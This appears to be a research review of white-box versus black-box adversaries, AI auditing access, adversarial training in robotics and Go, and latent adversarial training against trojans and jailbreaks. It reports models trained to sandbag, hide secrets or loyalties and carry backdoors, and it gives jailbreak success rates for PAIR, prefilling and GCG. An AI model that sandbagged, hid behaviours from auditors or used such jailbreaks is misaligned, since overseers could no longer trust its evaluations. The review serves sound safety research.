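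A possible explanation is that the task required little knowledge of the prompt. If one fixed perturbation makes GPT-2 swear regardless of what it has just written, an attacker can learn that perturbation and ignore its observations. The published samples fit this explanation, since some continuations in both groups just repeat one obscenity. Casper and colleagues do not report results for a single optimised perturbation applied to every prompt, which would have been a useful baseline. They also do not report a control for input size. White-box attackers received twice as many numbers, and a second summary of the prompt from an unrelated model might have sped up learning just as much.

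The paper also states no limit on the size of the perturbation, although it does limit the adversaries in its adversarial training experiment. The size matters for interpreting a success. If a small change produces toxic text, that suggests the model was already close to producing it. A very large change can override the prompt and more or less replace the model's computation with the attacker's.

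The experiment uses "black-box" in an unusual sense, which is the biggest problem for any conclusion about audits. Both kinds of attacker write into GPT-2's fourth layer, and only the white-box kind also reads from it. Someone who uses a model through a developer's interface can do neither. The experiment measures how much reading access helps an attacker that already has write access, and it includes no attacker limited to prompts. Researchers still commonly train reinforcement-learning attackers on language models with black-box access in the ordinary sense. For example, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave its attackers no access to the target's weights or token probabilities, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) scored its attackers on the target's responses.

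### Do latent attacks predict failures under ordinary prompts?

Casper and colleagues describe finding a latent attack as a relaxation of the problem of finding a prompt that makes the model fail. Relaxing a problem means dropping some of its constraints, which makes a solution easier to find but may admit solutions that break the original rules. Every prompt puts the model into some latent state, so an attacker who could set the latents freely could reproduce the effect of any prompt. But most latent states correspond to no prompt, because latents can vary continuously in thousands of dimensions, while there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

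A harmful output under perturbed latents therefore doesn't show that any prompt would produce it. Showing that no latent state makes a model misbehave would be more useful, because then no prompt could either. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such state exists. The GPT-2 attack is also too restricted to rule out harmful prompts. It outputs one vector for ten tokens, so it apparently shifts all ten in the same way, whereas a different prompt would change each token's latents differently. Even a perfect attacker of this kind could not reach the latent states of most other prompts.

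In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on a model's internals predict failures under ordinary inputs. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had gone through one of eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. The researchers attacked every version in 11 ways and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge came back. Five attacks searched for inputs. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its latents, deleting some of its weights (pruning), or training it further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning).

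Fine-tuning was the most powerful attack. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also contributed an input attack that most of the team couldn't access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be high enough, because changing a model's weights isn't a relaxation of changing its prompt, and in the exceptions it was too low.

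It can also be far too cautious. The table gives accuracy on the biology test for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
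| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Input attacks recovered almost nothing from the model trained with representation rerouting, while tampering recovered nearly everything. For an open-weight model, the tampering figure is the relevant one, because anyone can fine-tune the model. For a model that users can only prompt, that figure greatly overstates the danger from the input attacks tested. It can also rank such models in the wrong order, because representation rerouting held up better than random misdirection against input attacks but worse against tampering.

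Latent attacks didn't reliably exceed the best input attack, but they tended to succeed on the same versions. Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the best input attack would do. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, where the team names pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text as still predictive, but not latent perturbations. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear correlation between tampering and their own input attacks, although tampering did correlate well with a company's proprietary multi-turn attack.

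These results only moderately support the idea behind the GPT-2 experiment. All the models derive from Llama 3 8B, and most of the 65 are successive snapshots from eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues also optimised each latent perturbation to work on any prompt, whereas the GPT-2 attacker chooses a new one for each prompt.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

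Casper and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a developer may prefer to give auditors only black-box access, but a thorough evaluation may need more. In a heading in the June 2023 version, they wrote that black-box access "is insufficient for rigorous auditing", while in the final version they wrote that it "may be insufficient". The weaker wording suits the evidence better. The GPT-2 experiment included no attacker with the access an ordinary black-box auditor has, and the football experiment, where reading access clearly helped, covered one game and one kind of agent.

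A few months later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) used the stronger wording as the title of a paper with a broader argument, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They define white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. They call anything between this and black-box access "grey-box". By that definition, the football attackers had grey-box access because they read only some activations, although the paper cites their results as evidence for white-box access.

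A black-box auditor can find failures but can't try every input, so passing the audit means only that the inputs tried didn't cause a failure. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if the filter is easy to get around. With white-box access, an auditor can also run gradient-based attacks, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden capabilities, and use tools to interpret what it represents internally.

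The argument that white-box access produces better attacks is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They also point out that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with white-box access to open-weight models and then worked on the closed ones. This shows that gradients are valuable, but also that an auditor can sometimes benefit from them without white-box access to the model under audit.

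The paper's main example of interpretability is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's latents whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt. The logic is sound but will rarely apply, because a capable model has to represent what the user said in order to discuss it. A classifier will therefore nearly always find the difference, whether or not it influences the answers.

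*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, because black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Latent attacks don't have this advantage, as the GPT-2 experiment illustrates. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, but they differ over whether the extra access is worth its drawbacks, which include the risk of leaking a developer's models. Casper, Kolt and colleagues think developers can keep this risk low by letting auditors run white-box tests through a restricted interface or by hosting the auditors on site.

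### Auditors with and without access to internals

Several teams have since tested the value of access more directly, by hiding something in a model and seeing which methods find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret. Tools that read the first model's latents helped, but prefilling, a black-box method, helped more. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it. The team also noted that outside auditors at the time generally had only black-box access to models before release.

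In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text.

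The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. The extra information made the agent worse because some of it was misleading. For instance, one tool pushed the target's latents towards honesty, which often made the target confess to faults it didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

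I think internals may still be useful to an auditor despite this result. Several of the white-box tools read the target's activations on the same 50 general prompts every time, while the best black-box tools generated new prompts and could take hints from the agent. A behaviour that appears only in particular contexts may leave little trace on general prompts. When there is a trace, white-box tools can help. In one version of the models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight with a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successful runs each.

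Access to internals helped more in a contest with human auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A second team had to identify which ones. Black-box methods failed against models that imitated a weaker model's answers. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms on honest models given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly.

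They did slightly better once they could train the models, getting two right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything, because training reveals the ability either way.

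Other results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) looked for models secretly trained to insert biased content when doing one particular task. Comparing a model's internal states before and after this training identified the task no better than comparing its next-token probabilities. They call the second method black-box, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues would call it grey-box, since many users see only the finished text. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), by contrast, changing a model's internal states often revealed substantial bias where a standard black-box test had shown little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, which suggests that the first test was poorly designed as well as limited in access.

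Black-box audits can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five fixed techniques never detected a model's hidden loyalty to a particular person or group unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to. This is good evidence that black-box methods can miss something important, but it isn't evidence that white-box methods would have caught it.

Together, the comparisons don't support a general rule that auditors do better by reading a model's internals. They better support letting auditors change the model. Fine-tuning gave Che and colleagues their most cautious estimates and was the most effective detection method in the sandbagging game. Developers may also find it easier to grant than access to the internals, because an auditor can fine-tune a model through an interface without seeing its weights. Even the successful black-box tools require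 more than a chat window. Prefilling works only if the developer lets the auditor write part of the model's answer.

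## Does training against these adversaries make agents more robust?

There is little evidence that white-box adversaries make better training partners than ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues based their early claim of a benefit on four statistical tests, only one of which is significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the final version of their paper, they found no gain over black-box adversaries. Casper has since had more success with latent adversarial training, which uses gradient descent to perturb a model's latent representations without an adversarial policy.

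### How an adversary can make an agent more robust

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an agent while an adversary disturbed it. They developed the method for robots trained in simulation but used in the real world, where a load may be heavier or a floor more slippery. They reasoned that such differences act on a robot like extra forces, so an agent that has learned to withstand an adversary's pushes should cope better with unfamiliar mass and friction.

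Training against a single adversary can also make an agent overfit to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given situation, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. In the paper's experiments, agents trained against one adversary did well against it but badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three adversaries coped with both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

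Casper and colleagues adopted this version with three adversaries. At the start of each of the agent's training episodes, the program picks one of the three at random. At each timestep the agent chooses an action a_t, the adversary chooses a perturbation b_t, and the simulator carries out their sum. A limit on b_t stops the adversary from simply taking over. The agent tries to maximise its total reward and the adversary tries to minimise it:

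max over π_tgt, min over π_adv: E[ Σ_t γ^t r_tgt(s_t, a_t + b_t) ]

For a set number of rounds, only the agent learns. Its weights then stay fixed while the adversaries learn, and this cycle repeats until training ends.

White-box RARL (WB-RARL) differs from RARL only in what the adversaries observe. Besides the state, they receive the agent's action output and the activations of the second-to-last layer of its policy network, but not its value estimate. Unlike the football and GPT-2 attackers, they face a target that keeps learning, so what they have learned about its activations may go out of date each time the agent takes its turn to train.

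Casper and colleagues then tested every trained agent without an adversary in simulators with altered physics, using all 64 combinations of eight mass values and eight friction values. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, mass ranged from 0.2 to 3 times normal and friction from 0.05 to 1.9 times normal.

### The early versions reported a benefit

The 2022 preprint and the workshop version used HalfCheetah and the one-legged robot Hopper. The agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which, unlike PPO, keeps reusing old experience. Casper and colleagues trained 40 agents of each type for 2 million timesteps and kept the 20 that performed best at the end. The table gives the mean reward per episode over the 64 test conditions, with one-sided p values for the hypothesis that WB-RARL is better.

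| Environment | Plain RL | RARL | WB-RARL | p against plain RL | p against RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1019 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

Casper and colleagues concluded that the WB-RARL agents were more robust. With four tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the comparison with RARL on Hopper meets it. That comparison would also miss the threshold in a two-sided test (p = 0.018).

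The correction is strict, and it doesn't account for WB-RARL having the highest mean in both environments. Pooling the two environments with Stouffer's method, which combines evidence from independent tests, gives p values of about 0.03 against plain RL and 0.006 against RARL. This is stronger evidence for WB-RARL than the four separate tests provide.

But the stronger of the two pooled results depends mostly on Hopper, where ordinary RARL did worse than no adversary at all. In Vinitsky and colleagues' held-out Hopper tests, by contrast, training against three adversaries raised the mean reward from 472 to 1,598. Their tests and training algorithm differed from Casper's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the workshop experiment didn't reproduce RARL's supposed benefit, so beating RARL there is weak evidence of robustness. The gain over plain RL on Hopper was 6% and could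 easily be due to chance.

### The final version found no advantage over RARL

In the final version, Casper and colleagues used PPO, dropped Hopper, trained for 2.5 million timesteps and kept the best 25 of 50 agents. WB-RARL beat plain RL on the altered versions of HalfCheetah (one-sided p = 0.036). Ordinary RARL, the black-box version, also beat plain RL this time, and there was no sign of a difference between the two methods. Casper and colleagues write that WB-RARL brought no clear improvement over RARL, and they leave open whether white-box adversaries can help with robustness at all. They moved the experiment to an appendix and removed the robustness claim from the abstract.

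The paper doesn't explain the reversal or mention the earlier result. One caption still describes the older experiment, with results for 20 HalfCheetah and 20 Hopper agents, and states that white-box training generally does as well as the controls or better. The final version used 25 agents and has no Hopper experiment.

The conclusion changed more between the workshop and final versions than the evidence did. On HalfCheetah, neither version found that WB-RARL had a statistically significant advantage over RARL. The only comparison that had stayed significant after the correction was on Hopper, and the final version leaves Hopper out without showing that the result was wrong. The rest of the change may have come from a RARL baseline that wasn't working properly in the workshop version. Vinitsky and colleagues had used PPO, and once Casper and colleagues switched to it, RARL showed its expected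 benefit and WB-RARL had no lead. This is conjecture, because many things changed at once. Running both algorithms on both robots would settle it.

Finding no difference also doesn't mean the two methods are equally good. In the workshop version, a lead of 105 points over RARL on HalfCheetah gave a p value of 0.111, so it would have taken a lead of about 140 points, or 16%, to reach even the uncorrected threshold. An experiment with 25 agents per group is only slightly more sensitive and could easily miss a real improvement of 5% or 10%.

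### What keeping the best half does to the comparison

Both versions discard half of the agents before testing. The selection appears to use rewards in the unaltered simulator, so it doesn't directly pick the agents that did best on the robustness tests. A developer might naturally do the same, since reinforcement learning often fails for no obvious reason and it is possible to train several agents and keep the good ones. Pinto and colleagues note that in one walking task only a small fraction of training runs produced a stable walker.

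However, this selection can hide serious training failures. Suppose a white-box adversary is so disruptive that 20 of 40 agents never learn to run, while the other 20 become slightly more robust. Keeping only the best 20 removes every failure from the results, which makes the method look better than one that works moderately well every time. Results for all 40 agents would show whether this happened, but neither version reports them.

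Discarding the worst half of the agents can also make the p values too small. A t test estimates uncertainty from the spread among the agents, which the discarding reduces. The test also doesn't account for how the cut-off would vary from one experiment to the next. The size of the error depends on how closely performance in the normal simulator predicts performance in the altered ones. In the extreme case of a perfect correlation and normally distributed scores, the true standard error is about 1.37 times the test's estimate. The p value of 0.036 in the final version would then become about 0.09, and the 0.009 from Hopper about 0.04. With a weaker correlation, the correction would be much smaller.

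### Why a stronger attacker may not be a better training partner

It isn't clear that the white-box adversaries were stronger here, because Casper and colleagues report how the agents performed without adversaries, but not how much damage each kind of adversary did during training. The football results are a reason to expect more from WB-RARL only if they were, since an attacker that finds weaknesses faster should give the agent more to learn from.

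White-box access may not have helped much in HalfCheetah. In football, the target's latents may have saved the adversary from learning to interpret a large image. The state in HalfCheetah is already easy to read, since it consists of only 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The layer that the adversary reads has 256 numbers, so white-box access makes the adversary's input more than 15 times as large, and most of the added numbers are computed from that state.

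Even a much stronger adversary might not help. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can stop the agent from ever succeeding, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Their warning is about how much force the adversary has, but it could also apply to an adversary that uses limited force very well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) supports raising the difficulty gradually. Its method restrains the adversary so that the environment gets harder as training goes on, and its agents beat both robust and non-robust baselines on two tasks.

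Variety among the adversaries may matter more than their strength. The three adversaries in the population are useful only if they attack in different ways, and access to the same latents might lead all three to exploit the same weakness. No one has tested this for WB-RARL, but comparing the adversaries' perturbations in the same states would be an easy way to check.

The tests may also measure a different skill from the one the training develops. Low friction affects an agent in the same way whatever its network is computing, whereas a white-box adversary can time its pushes by the agent's internal state. An agent could become very good at resisting such pushes and be no better on a slippery floor. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that even ordinary adversaries of this type, which can only add to the agent's actions, can't imitate every change in mass or friction. A fairer test of WB-RARL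 would also measure resistance to adversaries, by freezing the trained agents and training new adversaries against them.

### Adversarial training in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) ran this kind of test on three defences for KataGo, the Go program that had lost to the ring attack. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, and the resulting version defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and a variant with a larger ring won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture.

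Their second defence resembles RARL. An attacker and a defender were trained in turn for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, the final defender reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the defender, won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 steps. A separately trained attacker, which had not played the earlier defenders, won 81% of games at 512 steps after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The defender's training did make attacks harder, since this attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, a different type of neural network, and the ring attack still won 78%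 of games.

These results show that testing against familiar attackers can be misleading. Most of the successful attacks used some form of ring, and the variants look almost the same to a person. The defenders learned to handle the rings they had seen but not slightly different ones.

They also suggest where white-box access might be useful. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. If reading the target's latents sped up the attackers tenfold, as it did in football, the same computing power would allow nearly seven times as many rounds. More rounds might still not be enough, because after nine the defender had not learned the general idea of a ring. Tseng and colleagues propose faster attack methods, such as latent adversarial training, as one route to a robust Go program.

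### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses gradients through the model's weights, rather than an adversarial policy, to calculate a new perturbation for each training example. This makes it fully white-box. Researchers had used it on image classifiers since at least 2018, mainly to protect them against small changes to the input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) asked whether it could also protect a model against failures that its developer has not thought of.

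They split a model into two parts. The early layers f turn an input x_i into latents, and the later layers g turn the latents into an output. With y_i as the correct output and L as the loss, which measures the error, the objective is

min over θ: Σ_i max over δ_i: L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

For each example, the attack takes several gradient steps on δ_i to increase the error, shrinking δ_i whenever it exceeds the limit ε. Training then updates the model's weights θ to reduce the error under that perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training works the same way but adds δ_i to the input x_i.

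A latent perturbation can stand in for an input that the developer never found, so training against it might remove a failure the developer didn't know about. The training is meant to remove such failures, not to stop an attacker who can edit latents.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested this by planting trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and then training on data without the triggers. On an image classifier, LAT gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training, both for the trojans and for 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on. On a text classifier, its advantage was only about 1%. This may be because adversarial training there also perturbed a kind of latent representation, the model's word embeddings, so the two methods differed mainly in which layer they attacked.

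The results for Llama 2, an open-weight chat model, were mixed. LAT removed the same trojans better than adversarial training with clean data from one dataset, and worse with clean data from another. Some configurations of both methods entrenched the trojans further. Casper, Schulze and colleagues also found LAT less predictable and harder to set up. The result depends on the choice of layer, and there is no principled way to choose ε, since a distance between latents has no obvious meaning. They tried several layers and chose one for its good ordinary and robust performance, which may make LAT look better than it would on a truly unforeseen failure.

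A developer who knows which behaviour to prevent can use a targeted version. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, paired each harmful request with a refusal y_i and a harmful answer ỹ_i. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely,

min over δ_i: L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i ),

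and the model learns to refuse in spite of it. Because both answers are fixed in advance, the attack can use gradients, unlike the one on GPT-2. The attack perturbs four layers, and only at the tokens of the request.

The table shows how often six attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the word embeddings and the latents.

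| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated prompt search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

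Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, the method was about as robust as R2D2, a defence that trains on text attacks, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The Llama 3 results don't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks, but on Llama 2 adding LAT to the embedding attacks improved average robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues could still break the Llama 3 model by hand with certain prompting strategies. They also report that targeted LAT helped remove backdoors (trojans) without knowledge of the trigger, and made unlearned knowledge harder to restore.

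*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT changes a model internally. The improvement it reports may help explain the jailbreak results, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive attacks designed with LAT in mind, and the Go defenders failed against adaptive attackers of this kind. The language models in the two 2024 papers also had at most 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about how well LAT would protect the far more capable models of 2026.
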